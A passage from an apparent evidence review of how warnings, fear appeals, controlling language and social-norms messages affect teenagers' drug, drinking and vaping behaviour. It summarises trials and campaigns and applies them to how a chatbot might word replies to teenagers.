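Much of the disagreement is about what to measure. Tannenbaum and colleagues averaged attitudes, intentions and behaviour, while critics of fear appeals wanted evidence about behaviour. The critics have a point, because changes in intentions only partly carry over into behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a systematic review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. In the only study that measured behaviour,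 people who saw a frightening flipchart were no more likely to get a tetanus vaccine than people who saw the same information without the fear appeal. A fear appeal should have had a good chance of working there, since vaccination is effective and is a one-time act.

According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* (Moussaoui, Claxton and Desrichard, 2021), the two sides largely agree that telling people how to avert a threat helps. The paper's own experiment did not show this. The researchers randomly assigned 230 adults, most of them in Mexico, to three versions of a Red Cross course on smoking, drinking, diet and exercise. One version described only the threat, another added practical advice afterwards, and the third put the advice first. Intentions to change did not differ significantly among the three groups. The researchers had planned for enough people to detect a medium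 effect, so they could easily have missed a small one.

A company that trains a chatbot doesn't need to settle the whole dispute, because neither side recommends frightening a teenager without giving her something useful to do. They disagree about whether to frighten her at all, and the answer probably depends on what she already believes.

### How much of the evidence concerns teenagers

Participants in the experiments that Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled averaged about 23 years old, and more than half of the samples were university students. Only 8% of Bigsby and Albarracín's samples were aged 13 to 18. The average effect of 0.35 for high school students suggests that fear appeals work about as well on them as on adults, but this estimate is based on only 17 samples, and its interval runs from almost zero to a medium effect.

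The individual studies of teenagers have mixed results. Among those that Tannenbaum and colleagues included, Smith and Stutts tested frightening anti-smoking adverts on adolescents and measured their smoking more than two weeks later. The effects were 0.29 for boys and 0.38 for girls, which is encouraging because the outcome was behaviour. Sturges and Rogers found that a stronger threat had an effect of 0.32 on teenagers' intentions when the message gave them a good way to cope, and 0.05 when it did not. Witte's model predicts this difference, but the study had only 45 teenagers, so chance could easily explain it.

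Witte and Morrison tested scare tactics to promote safer sex among 122 young people in juvenile detention and high schools, a group closer to at-risk adolescents than most samples. The effect was −0.32, even though the message included efficacy information. The sample is too small to show that the message did harm, but the result doesn't support using scare tactics with such teenagers.

Prior experience may also limit the effect of frightening messages. In an experiment by Smart and Fejer, published in 1974, frightening messages about marijuana had no clear effect on the intentions of either users (−0.17) or non-users (−0.05), but a frightening message about a fictional drug had an effect of 1.66. Participants knew nothing else about the fictional drug, while many had probably heard about marijuana from people who used it. Similarly, if the girl's friends have taken MDMA several times without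 obvious harm, a warning that it kills people may make her trust the chatbot less. She may be more willing to believe that serious reactions are uncommon but hard to predict, and that her friends' tablets are a poor guide to hers.

### Car crashes and prison visits

Road-safety campaigns often show young drivers the aftermath of a crash. Carey and colleagues pooled 13 experiments on such messages, with 3,044 people, most of them aged about 17 to 30. Seeing a message had a correlation of 0.64 with feeling afraid, but only 0.03 with driving more safely, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The experiments measured driving through stated intentions, simulators and tests in which people chose a speed while watching a video, so an effect on real roads remains possible. Still, the fear a message causes is not good evidence that it makes people drive more safely.

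Scared Straight began in the 1970s at a New Jersey prison, where men serving long sentences frightened visiting teenagers by describing prison life, often shouting at them, in the hope of deterring them from crime. The idea spread widely after a 1978 documentary about it won an Academy Award.

In a 2013 systematic review for Cochrane, Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues found nine trials of Scared Straight and similar programmes, which take young people to visit prisons. The trials included 946 young people, almost all boys. In the seven trials that could be pooled, the programmes raised the odds of committing a new offence (odds ratio 1.68, 95% confidence interval 1.20 to 2.36). If 30 in every 100 teenagers in the control group offended again, about 42 in every 100 would have done so after a prison visit.

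It is less clear why the visits did harm. The boys may have defended themselves against the fear by deciding that prison did not scare them. They also spent the day with other boys who had been in trouble, and some may have admired the prisoners. The trials did not separate these explanations. A chatbot's warning involves neither a group nor a prison, so the odds ratio does not estimate the harm a frightening reply would do. But the adults who ran the visits meant well and had a vivid message, and without control groups they could not tell that they were making things worse.

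### The Real Cost

The best recent evidence in favour of frightening teenagers comes from The Real Cost, a campaign by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It began in 2014 with adverts against smoking and added adverts against vaping in 2018. One of the first vaping adverts showed worm-like creatures moving under teenagers' skin.

Noar, Gottfredson and colleagues tested the vaping adverts in a randomised trial, *Impact of Vaping Prevention Advertisements on US Adolescents* (2022). They recruited 1,514 teenagers aged 13 to 17 who vaped or were open to vaping. Over three weeks, one group watched the campaign's adverts about damage to health, another watched its adverts about addiction, and a control group watched neutral videos about vaping. Both sets of adverts left teenagers less open to vaping than the neutral videos did. The trial is unusually relevant because all the participants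 were teenagers at raised risk, but its main outcome was how open they said they were to vaping in future.

The FDA reported in 2025 that the campaign had kept about 450,000 young people from starting to vape in one year. That estimate concerns behaviour, but it relies on comparing young people who had seen more of the adverts with those who had seen fewer. Exposure was not random, and teenagers who notice anti-vaping adverts may differ from others in ways that also affect whether they vape. The campaign probably prevented some vaping, but the number is uncertain.

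Witte's model suggests why these adverts might work without much practical advice. A teenager who has never vaped can avoid the threat by continuing not to vape, whereas a daily user has to get through withdrawal. Frightening messages may therefore work better in universal prevention than in a conversation with someone who is already addicted.

An experiment in China gives some support to this distinction. Sun, Wang and Jiang (2021), in *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat, Fear, Anger*, showed 333 people aged 35 or under messages about vaping that varied in threat and efficacy. Messages with high threat and high efficacy increased people's fear and their motivation to avoid vaping, but also their anger. In separate analyses of adolescents and young smokers, these messages did not make either group see vaping as riskier. The measure of motivation was flawed because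 one item asked people whether they agreed that they had never vaped and did not want to, and a message cannot change whether someone has already vaped.

### One vaping warning written three ways

The 16-year-old who vapes every day might ask a chatbot whether vaping is really that bad. To add a step to its warning, the chatbot needs one that he can take and that works. Graham, Cha and colleagues tested a free text-message programme in a 2024 trial with about 1,500 American teenagers who vaped and were interested in quitting. After seven months, 38% of those who got the programme had not vaped in the past month, compared with 28% of the control group. The chatbot could use that result in a warning, or leave out the warning and offer only the step:

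| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Threat alone | "Nicotine is very addictive, and vaping can damage your lungs. The longer you keep going, the harder it may be to stop." |
| Threat with a step | "Nicotine is very addictive, and vaping can damage your lungs. There are free text programmes that help teenagers quit. In a trial of one, 38% had stopped after seven months, compared with 28% of those who didn't get it. You could sign up today." |
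| Step alone | "There are free text programmes that help teenagers quit vaping. In a trial of one, 38% had stopped after seven months, compared with 28% of those who didn't get it. You could sign up today." |

No trial has compared these three texts, so any prediction has to come from the broader evidence. The threat alone would probably make him slightly keener to quit, in line with the average effect of 0.21 for messages without efficacy information. It would be less likely to change what he does, especially if he has tried to quit before. He also probably already knows that nicotine is addictive.

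The message that pairs a threat with a step has the best support. It includes a statement that the step works, and this kind of efficacy information helped in the meta-analysis by Bigsby and Albarracín. The step is also a one-time act, signing up, which leads into the much harder daily task of not vaping. Tannenbaum and colleagues suggest that researchers look for ways to present repeated behaviours as single acts, but it isn't yet known whether this makes fear appeals more effective.

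The step alone could do very little or nearly as much as the full message, depending on who reads it. In the six studies that Peters, Ruiter and Kok pooled, efficacy made no difference when the threat was low, so a teenager who sees nothing wrong with vaping would probably ignore the offer. But one who writes that he has a cough and can't stop is already worried, and he needs the programme more than another warning about his lungs. The teenagers in the text-message trial, like him, already wanted to quit.

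The designer of a poster has to guess whether its readers are worried, but a chatbot can often tell from the message, or ask. A girl who asks how much MDMA is safe to take at a party seems to know that some amount is dangerous. Telling her "MDMA kills people" would frighten her more without giving her anything to do about it. Safety facts and plain advice not to take it would be more useful, especially with a single step she can carry out whatever she decides about the drug, such as calling an ambulance if anyone at the party becomes very hot and confused.

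## Why do warnings and orders sometimes push teenagers the other way?

Orders and controlling language tend to annoy people and make them argue back, and teenagers seem to mind them more than younger children do. There is much less evidence that annoyed teenagers do the opposite of what adults wanted. The best-known apparent example is an American advertising campaign against marijuana that cost more than a billion dollars, but it may not have backfired, and if it did, the reason may not have been annoyance.

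### What reactance is and how researchers measure it

In 1966, the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that when someone threatens a freedom that people believe they have, they feel an urge to restore it. He called this reactance. The girl who plans to take MDMA on Saturday probably believes that what she does at a party is up to her. If a chatbot writes "You must not go to that party", she may get angry and think of objections, such as that her friends were fine last time. She could restore her freedom by taking the drug. She could also decide that the chatbot is useless, which *Threat to Freedom and the Detrimental Effect of Avoidance Goal Frames* calls derogating the source of the threat. Only taking the drug would be a backfire, but losing her trust would matter too.

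Brehm thought that researchers could not measure reactance directly and had to infer it from its effects. This made the theory hard to test, since almost any failed message could count as evidence for it. In 2005, James Dillard and Lijiang Shen proposed a way to measure it. They gave university students messages about flossing or heavy drinking, asked how irritated, angry, annoyed and aggravated they felt, and had them write down their thoughts. Anger and unfavourable thoughts were so closely related that Dillard and Shen treated them as two signs of a single reaction. Many researchers now measure reactance this way and ask separately whether people felt the message threatened their freedom.

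Some people are also more prone to reactance than others. Researchers usually measure this by asking people whether they agree with statements such as "regulations trigger a sense of resistance in me". According to *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, several studies have found more reactance in younger people than in older ones. But a general tendency to resist may be only weakly related to how someone reacts to a particular message, so a rebellious teenager won't necessarily resist every warning.

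### Experiments that changed the wording

In a study published in 2003, Grandpre and colleagues tested messages about smoking on American pupils in fourth, seventh and tenth grade, aged roughly 10, 13 and 16. Explicit messages told pupils what to do, while implicit ones let them draw their own conclusion. Older pupils resisted the explicit messages more, thought less of their source and were more interested in hearing the other side. This also happened with messages in favour of smoking, which suggests that the pupils objected to being told what to do as well as to the advice.

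In a related experiment, pupils found teenage speakers less controlling than adults who gave explicit messages, but more controlling than adults who gave implicit ones. A chatbot therefore probably doesn't need to imitate a teenager to avoid sounding bossy, and it may do better as a polite adult.

Miller and colleagues (2007) varied the wording of a health message for university students. Some versions used controlling phrases and others made suggestions. Some ended with a short postscript telling readers the choice was theirs. Controlling language made students feel the message threatened their freedom, and the postscript reduced that feeling. Students also responded better to concrete wording than to abstract wording. A message can be specific without being controlling. For example, "Take a break from dancing every half hour" is as concrete as "You must stop dancing every half hour".

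*Investigating the Effects of Threatening Language, Message Framing, and Reactance*, an article about organ donation campaigns, lists "you must", "you have to" and "you need" as phrases that people often find threatening, and offers "you may", "you could" and "consider" as alternatives. It also criticises an earlier experiment whose forceful message told readers to "stop the denial" and said that a reasonable person would agree to be a donor. Few health services would write that, so experiments with such rude messages probably exaggerate how much an ordinary "you should" puts people off.

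Controlling words provoke anger more reliably than they reduce persuasion. In *Examining the Use of Alternative Restoration Scripts on the Psychological Reactance Process*, Bernard gave 396 people messages about exercise and nutrition. Forceful language made them angrier and prompted more negative thoughts than mild language did, as reactance theory predicts, but it also produced more positive attitudes. PsyPost's *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* describes research in which people who felt more reactance were less persuaded, but the link was modest.

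Many smokers resent cigarette warnings but can apparently still take them seriously. *Effect of Graphic Cigarette Warnings on Smoking Intentions in Young Adults* tested whether graphic warnings backfired among people who scored high on reactance and found that they did not. Occasional smokers who saw the warnings reported weaker intentions to smoke or stronger intentions to quit. *Does Reactance against Cigarette Warning Labels Matter?* cites an earlier study of adult smokers in which a tendency to reactance did not hinder quitting.

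Milder wording is still a sensible default for a chatbot. It has almost no downside, and a teenager who isn't annoyed is more likely to keep reading. But nobody has shown that changing "must" to "could" would by itself keep many teenagers from taking a drug.

### The National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign

The US Congress provided more than $1.2 billion between 1998 and 2004 for adverts and other publicity to keep young people off drugs, especially marijuana. The White House Office of National Drug Control Policy ran the campaign and consulted more than 200 experts. Leading advertising agencies made most of the adverts for free. Some adverts taught ways to refuse drugs, some promoted other activities or the idea that most young people don't use drugs, and others described the harm drugs do.

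The adverts ran nationwide, so there was no control group. Robert Hornik and colleagues published the main results in 2008. *Evaluation of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign* (Orwin, Cadell and colleagues, 2006) and *The Best Laid Plans* (Hornik and Jacobsohn, 2009) give more detail. Interviewers visited 8,117 young people aged 9 to 18 at home and returned up to three times before mid-2004. About 65% of those selected took part at first, and 86% to 93% of those still eligible took part in each later round. Participants answered privately on a laptop, where they also watched recent adverts and reported how often they had seen them.

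The researchers then compared young people who remembered many adverts with those who remembered few. They adjusted for many other differences, including school performance, friends' marijuana use, thrill-seeking and parents' own drug use. They also checked whether the adverts people remembered in one interview predicted their answers in the next, about a year later. This made them less likely to mistake an effect of marijuana use for a cause of it.

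The campaign reached its audience. The typical participant remembered seeing two or three anti-drug adverts a week. The share who remembered seeing the campaign's own television adverts at least weekly rose from 37% in 2000 to 74% in early 2004. Participants also rated them favourably, at an average of 0.78 on a scale from −2 to +2.

None of this seems to have reduced marijuana use, which was about the same in 2004 as in 2000. Among young people who had never used marijuana at one interview, those who remembered the most adverts gave slightly worse answers at the next:

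| Answer at the next interview | Fewest adverts remembered | Most adverts remembered | Clear of chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would definitely not use marijuana in the next year (any anti-drug adverts) | 82.3% | 78.4% | Yes |
| Believed that few others their age used it regularly (campaign television adverts) | 62.7% | 53.5% | Yes |
| Had started using marijuana (campaign television adverts) | 10.4% | 12.1% | No |

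After disappointing early results, the drug policy office redesigned the campaign in late 2002. The new version targeted 14- to 16-year-olds with harder-hitting adverts, all about the harm that marijuana does. Young people who remembered more of these adverts in early 2003 were more likely to have started using marijuana a year later. The association was weak, at 0.19 on the same scale as a correlation (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.34). Orwin and colleagues were cautious about this result because it depended partly on an unusually low rate of first use among those who remembered the fewest adverts, which they couldn't explain. The adverts showed no sign of helping existing users either, about a quarter of whom quit within a year whether or not they had seen many adverts.

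#### Was it reactance?

Reactance is an obvious explanation. Teenagers heard from adults several times a week that they should not use marijuana, and the results were worst after the adverts became more forceful. A project listed on Grantome, a database of research grants, proposed to test reactance along with several other explanations.

Other results fit the reactance explanation poorly. Participants rated the adverts favourably and generally disagreed that they exaggerated the problem, which would be odd if the adverts had made them angry. The groups with the strongest association between seeing the adverts and first use included girls, 12- and 13-year-olds, and young people at lower risk of using drugs. If reactance were the main cause, older and more rebellious teenagers should have responded worst.

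Nottage and colleagues describe another analysis of the campaign that included 2,993 adolescents. Marijuana users who liked the adverts used less of it a year later, but liking the adverts made no clear difference among non-users. This could mean that irritating adverts fail with users, or that users who were ready to cut down found the adverts more convincing.

Orwin and colleagues considered a different explanation, that seeing so many adverts about marijuana made young people think its use was common. Those who remembered more adverts were more likely to think their peers used it. Among all non-users, 21% of those who thought at least some of their peers used it regularly had started by the next interview, compared with 9% of those who thought few or none did. The harder-hitting adverts may have unintentionally given a stronger impression that use was common. This explanation has more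 direct support than reactance, but it is still a hypothesis, because teenagers whose friends use marijuana will both notice its use more and have more chances to try it.

#### How strong is the evidence of harm?

The drug policy office rejected the evaluation. *ONDCP Media Campaign* (2006), a review by GAO, Congress's auditors, describes the office's objections. The office argued that advertisers rarely try to prove that a campaign changed behaviour, because it is so difficult. GAO replied that the office had promised the evaluation would show whether the campaign worked, and that an expert panel had called the evaluation's statistical methods "state-of-the-art".

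The office also suggested that repeated questions about marijuana had made participants think drug use was common. This might have raised everyone's answers, but both groups were asked the questions, so it doesn't easily explain why people who remembered more adverts differed from those who remembered fewer. The office also pointed to falling marijuana use in national surveys. But in one large school survey, the fall had begun before this phase of the campaign. Teenage births and juvenile violence were also falling.

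A better objection is that teenagers who are becoming curious about marijuana may notice and remember more adverts about it, so the adverts would seem to cause an interest that was already there. The researchers adjusted for many signs of risk, but no survey can measure everything that leads a 14-year-old to try marijuana. Scheier (2010) later analysed the same survey and got different results from the earlier reports. GAO mentions a study in two communities in which the adverts seemed to help thrill-seeking teenagers and make no difference to others.

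The evaluation gives good reason to think the campaign did little or nothing to reduce marijuana use, because even a modest benefit from a campaign of that size and reach should have been visible. Hornik and Jacobsohn call the evidence of harm tentative, so a company should not cite the campaign as proof that warnings make teenagers take drugs. It also should not assume that a warning is harmless because teenagers remember it and say they like it.

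### Appeals to status, respect and independence

David Yeager, Ronald Dahl and Carol Dweck argued in 2018 that many programmes fail because they treat teenagers like younger children. In their view, puberty makes young people more sensitive to whether others respect them and give them status. A lesson that tells a 15-year-old what is good for her can imply that she is too immature to work it out. They point to anti-bullying programmes, which on average reduced bullying among pupils up to about age 13 but had no effect on older ones. The difference between age groups could also have other causes. For example, bullying among older teenagers may be harder for teachers to see.

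One experiment supporting this argument used Vegemite, a salty yeast spread that most Americans dislike, as a stand-in for unpleasant medicine. Young adults were more likely to swallow a spoonful after a respectful request that explained the reasons than after a condescending instruction. The experiment is closer to real behaviour than a questionnaire, but eating Vegemite in a laboratory is a much less serious decision than taking a pill at a party.

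#### Healthy eating as defiance

Christopher Bryan, Yeager and colleagues tried to make healthy eating a way of asserting independence. In a trial published in 2016, they randomly assigned 536 eighth-graders, aged about 13 or 14, to read one of several texts. One group read about how food companies engineer junk food to be hard to resist and market it to young children, and about young people who were fighting back by eating well. The others read ordinary health advice or something unrelated to food. The next day, at a seemingly unrelated event, the school offered all the pupils snacks and drinks. Those who had read about the food companies chose options with less sugar than the others did.

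The earlier trial followed pupils for only a day, so the team ran a longer one, published in 2019. Pupils again read about the companies' tactics, and then drew over junk food adverts to make them more truthful. The researchers used cafeteria records to track what pupils bought over the following three months. Boys who had this lesson bought about 31% fewer unhealthy snacks and drinks than boys who had ordinary health education. Both boys and girls developed more negative gut reactions to junk food marketing, and these lasted three months.

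Girls' purchases were about the same after either lesson. The researchers suspected that ordinary health education had worked on girls partly because its mention of calories made them worry about their weight. If so, the lesson about marketing may still be the better choice for girls, because it does not depend on that worry. A chatbot that answers questions about dieting should take into account that a message can improve what a teenager buys for lunch while making her feel worse about her body.

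The second trial replicated the first, but the same team ran both, and nobody knows whether the effect outlasted the school year. Teenagers are also easier to turn against a snack company than against a drug their friends are offering them.

#### Anti-smoking and anti-drug campaigns

An American campaign called "truth" had used a similar idea against smoking since 2000. Its adverts showed rebellious young people exposing how tobacco companies marketed cigarettes and hid their dangers. Tobacco companies also ran their own campaigns, including one with the slogan "Think. Don't Smoke." *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs* compared the two in a survey that followed young people over time. Those who remembered "truth" were less likely to start smoking. Those who remembered "Think. Don't Smoke." reported stronger intentions to smoke soon, though they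 weren't clearly more likely to start. The slogan is an order, so reactance may have played a part, but the companies also had little reason to make an effective advert.

Michael Slater and colleagues applied the idea to marijuana. Their campaign, "Be Under Your Own Influence", presented avoiding drugs as a way to stay in control of one's life and pursue one's ambitions. In a first trial across 16 communities, about half as many pupils started using marijuana where the campaign ran as where it did not. A second trial in 20 communities only partly replicated this result.

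During the second trial, the drug policy office was running "Above the Influence", a national campaign on the same theme that had replaced the earlier adverts in late 2005. In results published in 2011, 8% of pupils who knew the national campaign had started using marijuana, compared with 12% of those who did not. Slater's team thought that the national campaign had already reached pupils in the comparison communities, so the local one had less to add.

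This explanation is reasonable, but it also makes a disappointing trial look better. Pupils had not been randomly assigned to see "Above the Influence", and ambitious teenagers might have paid more attention to adverts about ambition. Drug War Facts' *Evaluation of Revamped Media Campaign* quotes the study's response to this possibility, which is that the earlier national adverts had shown no such favourable pattern. *Exposure to the Above the Influence antidrug advertisements and adolescent marijuana use* (2011) measures exposure by how much advertising ran in 210 media markets, rather than by what pupils remembered. More advertising was associated with less marijuana use among eighth-grade girls, but not among boys or older pupils.

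Messages about harm can work too, and The Real Cost may have reduced smoking as well as vaping. *Association Between The Real Cost Media Campaign and Smoking Initiation Among Youths* estimates that the campaign's adverts kept about 348,000 young people from starting to smoke between 2014 and 2016. Some of those adverts also appealed to independence by showing addiction as a bully who orders teenagers around. They presented cigarettes as the threat to teenagers' freedom, so the adults who made them could take the teenagers' side.

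### When a direct order is right

A direct instruction is best in an emergency. If the girl writes from the party that her friend is burning hot and doesn't know where she is, the chatbot should tell her to call an ambulance now. "You could consider calling someone" would be dangerous because it implies that waiting is reasonable. Reactance is also less likely here, since she has asked what to do and isn't defending her freedom to choose otherwise. If she hesitates because she fears the police or her parents, a short reason will probably help more than a repeated order.

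A chatbot can state a risk plainly without giving an order. For example, "No amount of MDMA is reliably safe, and not taking it is the safest choice" is direct but leaves the decision to the teenager. Making the risk sound debatable to avoid saying "don't" would be less honest and possibly more harmful. The experiments on wording are a reason to avoid phrasing the chatbot's opinion as a command when there is time to talk, but not a reason to hide that opinion.

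Stressing choice would also be wrong when a teenager has little of it. A girl whose older boyfriend is pressing her to take a drug needs to know that he has no right to and that other people can help. "It's up to you" could sound as if she were responsible for the pressure.

### Can an appeal to independence be manipulative?

Sellers of harmful products also appeal to independence. The e-cigarette brand blu used the slogan "Take Back Your Freedom". In one experiment, teenagers who saw anti-smoking adverts from tobacco companies had no weaker intentions to smoke, but viewed the companies more favourably. A company that wants teenagers to spend more time with its chatbot could also misuse the appeal to independence, by training the model to agree that their parents don't understand them. This would feel respectful to the teenagers and might keep them from asking an adult for help.

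The food marketing trials are easier to defend because the lesson gave pupils true information relevant to their choice. A chatbot could tell the girl that whoever sells the tablets has little reason to find out what is in them. That is a real reason not to trust the tablets, whether or not it appeals to her wish to be independent. "Confident people don't take MDMA" is worse because it is untrue and relies on her fear of looking insecure.

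Another useful test is whether the company could explain its wording to her without spoiling the effect. A respectful tone passes easily, and so does a reminder that she will be the one deciding on Saturday. A chatbot that pretends to have no view while steering her towards one answer would fail, and she would have good reason to be angry if she noticed. *The Following Message Might Make You Mad* (2011) suggests building openness into the message itself, by warning people in advance that a health message may irritate them so that they are prepared for the feeling.

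## What happens when teenagers are told what their peers do?

Researchers suspected that the US government's anti-marijuana adverts had made drug use look common. Social norms programmes try to do the opposite by telling young people that fewer of their peers drink or take drugs than they think. In trials, mostly with university students, this has reduced drinking very slightly or not at all. It may also encourage people who drink less than average to drink more.

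### Do young people overestimate their peers?

The girl who plans to take MDMA on Saturday wrote that "everyone" is doing it. This is a descriptive norm, a belief about what others do. She may also believe that her friends would think less of her for refusing, which is an injunctive norm, a belief about what others approve of. According to social norms theory, young people overestimate how much their peers drink and take drugs, and how much their peers approve of it, so they drink more to keep up or see no reason to cut down. If the theory is right, correcting these estimates should lower their own use.

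In *Peer substance use overestimation among French university students* (2010), Riou Franca, Dautzenberg and colleagues asked 731 students in and around Paris how many out of ten fellow students smoked, drank or used cannabis. They compared the guesses with what each class reported about itself. Of the students, 84% overestimated smoking, 56% heavy drinking and 55% cannabis use, but only 37% overestimated drinking in general. Students who used cannabis more than once a week had about 2.4 times non-users' odds of overestimating its use. They may have assumed that others were like them, or they may have mixed with other users.

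Pape (2012) argues in *Young people's overestimation of peer substance use* that researchers have exaggerated how large the overestimate is. Many surveys ask how much "the typical student" drinks. Researchers mean the average student, but respondents may picture a typical drinker and forget those who don't drink. The figure that their guesses are compared with may also be too low, because people understate their own drinking and heavy drinkers may be less likely to answer surveys. In an experiment that Pape describes, adolescents were far more likely to say that their peers drank if the same questionnaire also asked about their own drinking. Asking the two questions separately reduced the overestimate but did not remove it.

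Some teenagers underestimate how many of their peers have used cannabis. Pape analysed a survey of 11,158 Norwegian senior high school pupils, whose average age was about 17. Although 14% had used cannabis, two-thirds guessed that no more than 10% of pupils their age in the area had done so. Others have no firm belief. In the same survey, 38% of 15- and 16-year-olds said they didn't know whether half of their age group in Norway had used cannabis. A chatbot should therefore find out what a teenager believes before it corrects her.

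### What happened when households learned the average

In the best-known experiment on this kind of message, *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms* (2007), Schultz, Nolan and colleagues studied electricity use in 290 households in San Marcos, California. The researchers read the meters over two weeks and later left a card on each door. It gave the household's daily use, the neighbourhood average (a descriptive norm) and tips for saving energy. Half of the households, chosen at random, also got an injunctive norm in the form of a hand-drawn face, which smiled if they had used less than average and frowned if they had used more.

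The table shows average daily use, in kilowatt-hours, before the first card and in the week after it:

| Household | Card | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above average | Average only | 21.47 | 20.25 | −1.22 |
| Above average | Average and frown | 20.63 | 18.91 | −1.72 |
| Below average | Average only | 10.38 | 11.27 | +0.89 |
| Below average | Average and smile | 10.34 | 10.58 | +0.24 |

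Heavy users cut back, but light users who saw only the average used about 9% more electricity than before. Light users who also got a smile showed no clear increase. In the three weeks after the households received a second card, light users who got no smile were still using 0.98 kilowatt-hours a day more than at the start, compared with 0.10 more for those who got one.

The same thing could happen to a teenager who drinks less than most. Schultz and colleagues give the example of a campaign telling students that most of their peers have "four or fewer drinks when they party". A heavy drinker may take this as a reason to cut down, but a student who doesn't drink learns that she is unusual. Some students also underestimate how much others drink, and would learn from an accurate figure that drinking is more common than they thought. Approval, such as telling the non-drinker she is making a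 good choice, might keep these students from drinking more.

However, every household in the experiment got a card, so the experiment could not show what would have happened without one. A family that was away during the first readings would use more electricity afterwards regardless of the card, and a family that had visitors then would use less. This drift of extreme results towards the average is called regression to the mean. *The power of regression to the mean* (2015) describes two similar experiments with students, one on eating fruit and one on unhealthy snacks, which included groups that received no message. Telling students the average did not change what they ate in either experiment.

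Regression to the mean can't easily explain the effect of the smile, because the researchers drew it for a randomly chosen half of the light users. But the effect was modest. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that chance could explain the difference between the two groups of light users in the first week, though less easily in the following three weeks.

Larger trials have since confirmed that such messages can save electricity. Schultz, Nolan and colleagues (2018) describe how the company Opower sent households reports that combined a comparison with neighbours and a sign of approval. Across more than 100 programmes, these households used 2% to 5% less electricity on average than randomly chosen households that got no report. These trials are good evidence that the combined message works, but people's friends don't pressure them to use more electricity.

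### Trials with students

American universities adopted the idea before there was much evidence for it. By 2002, nearly half of the 746 colleges in a Harvard survey had used it in some form against heavy drinking. Typical posters told students how little most people on their campus drank.

William DeJong and colleagues tested such campaigns by randomly assigning colleges to run one or not. In their first trial, published in 2006 and covering 18 colleges, students at colleges with a campaign ended up drinking less than students at the others. A second trial at 14 colleges, published in 2009, found no benefit. The researchers suspected that the colleges in the second trial had more bars and shops selling alcohol nearby, and a later analysis of both trials supported this. Students surrounded by bars may reasonably trust what they see more than a poster. But the researchers proposed this explanation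 after seeing the results, so it needs to be tested in a new trial.

In a 2015 review for Cochrane, Foxcroft and colleagues collected 70 trials of social norms information with about 45,000 university and college students. Many of these trials gave students personal feedback, by computer, by post or in person, comparing their drinking with that of their peers. At least four months later, the information had reduced how much students drank by 0.08 standard deviations, which would mean about one drink fewer a week for students who had about 13.7. The reviewers concluded that the benefits were too small to matter in practice.

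Such a small effect could still matter across millions of chatbot users, but it is uncertain whether a 15-year-old would benefit as much as a university student. Most students in these trials were old enough to live away from home, and many drank regularly. Most 15-year-olds don't drink, so more of them are like the households that used little electricity.

In the most impressive trial with younger pupils, Elizabeth Paluck and colleagues (2016) worked with 56 middle schools in New Jersey, where pupils are about 11 to 14. In a random half of the schools, they invited a small group of pupils to take a public stand against bullying and other conflict, for instance by making posters, but gave pupils no statistics. Over the year, these schools recorded about 30% fewer disciplinary reports of conflict between pupils than the other schools. The effect was stronger where the group included more of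 the pupils who got the most attention from their peers.

In this trial, pupils could see classmates they knew disapproving of conflict, which is probably more convincing than reading a percentage. A chatbot can't reproduce that, because it isn't one of the girl's classmates and the others at her school can't see what it tells her. The result is also about conflict and may not apply to drug use, which pupils usually hide better from teachers.

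Evans, Andrade and colleagues (2020) tested a similar approach to preventing drug use in *Peer-to-Peer Social Media as an Effective Prevention Strategy*. They trained 46 older pupils at three Maryland high schools to post prevention messages on social media. The 14- and 15-year-olds at these schools who reported seeing more of the programme had weaker intentions to use drugs. But the study had no comparison schools, and teenagers who already disapproved of drugs may have been more likely to follow or remember the posts.

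### A 15-year-old's guess about drinking

Suppose a 15-year-old in the United States writes to a chatbot, "i'm literally the only one in my year who doesn't drink". The chatbot asks how many students in her year drink, and she guesses seven in ten.

In a yearly survey of American pupils, 24% of tenth-graders, who are mostly 15 or 16, said they had drunk alcohol in the past 12 months (Miech, Johnston and colleagues, 2025, *Monitoring the Future National Survey Results on Drug Use, 1975–2025*). 82% said they had used no alcohol, cannabis, cigarettes or nicotine vapes in the past 30 days. The researchers think pupils slightly under-report their drug use, but that would explain only a small part of the gap between 24% and her guess of 70%.

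The chatbot could reply, "It can feel that way, but in a 2025 survey about three in four American tenth-graders hadn't drunk any alcohol in the past year. Your school may be different, but you're far from the only one, and not drinking is a good choice." This reply corrects her estimate and expresses approval, as the smile on the card did.

The same survey could also support a harmful reply. "Teenage drinking is a serious problem, and nearly a quarter of tenth-graders drank last year" is true, but it draws her attention to the people who drink. It would be worse to tell her that hardly anyone overdoes it, since only 2% had five or more drinks in a row in the past two weeks. That is also accurate and might reassure a worried parent, but it suggests to a girl who doesn't drink that a few drinks would be normal. No trial has compared these replies, so these predictions are based on the theory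 and the electricity experiment.

News about a rising trend can mislead in the same way. The share of tenth-graders who had used heroin in the past year rose from 0.1% in 2024 to 0.5% in 2025. A chatbot could truthfully say that heroin use had increased fivefold, and a teenager might not realise that 199 out of 200 tenth-graders had not used it that year.

The chatbot also needs to use figures for the right age and time period. In tenth grade, 61% had never used alcohol, cannabis or nicotine, so it can tell a 15-year-old that most people her age have never tried any of them. That would be false for a 17-year-old, because only 41% of twelfth-graders had never used any of the three. It could still tell her that most twelfth-graders hadn't drunk alcohol in the past year, since 41% had.

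### When the risky behaviour is common in her own group

Some teenagers who say that everyone around them vapes or drinks are nearly right. In the survey's more detailed report, Miech, Patrick and colleagues (2026) found that 22% of tenth-graders in rural areas had vaped nicotine in the past year, compared with 15% in cities. Among twelfth-graders who did not expect to finish a four-year degree, 35% had used some form of nicotine in the past 30 days, about twice the share among those who expected to. The share within one group of friends can be much higher.

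A teenager's friends may also drink more than the average pupil. Pape cites studies in which pupils named as friends by many others drank more than the rest. A girl who says that most of her friends drink could therefore be right, even if most pupils in her year don't. In that case, quoting a national figure would not correct a mistake, and she might conclude that the chatbot knows nothing about her life.

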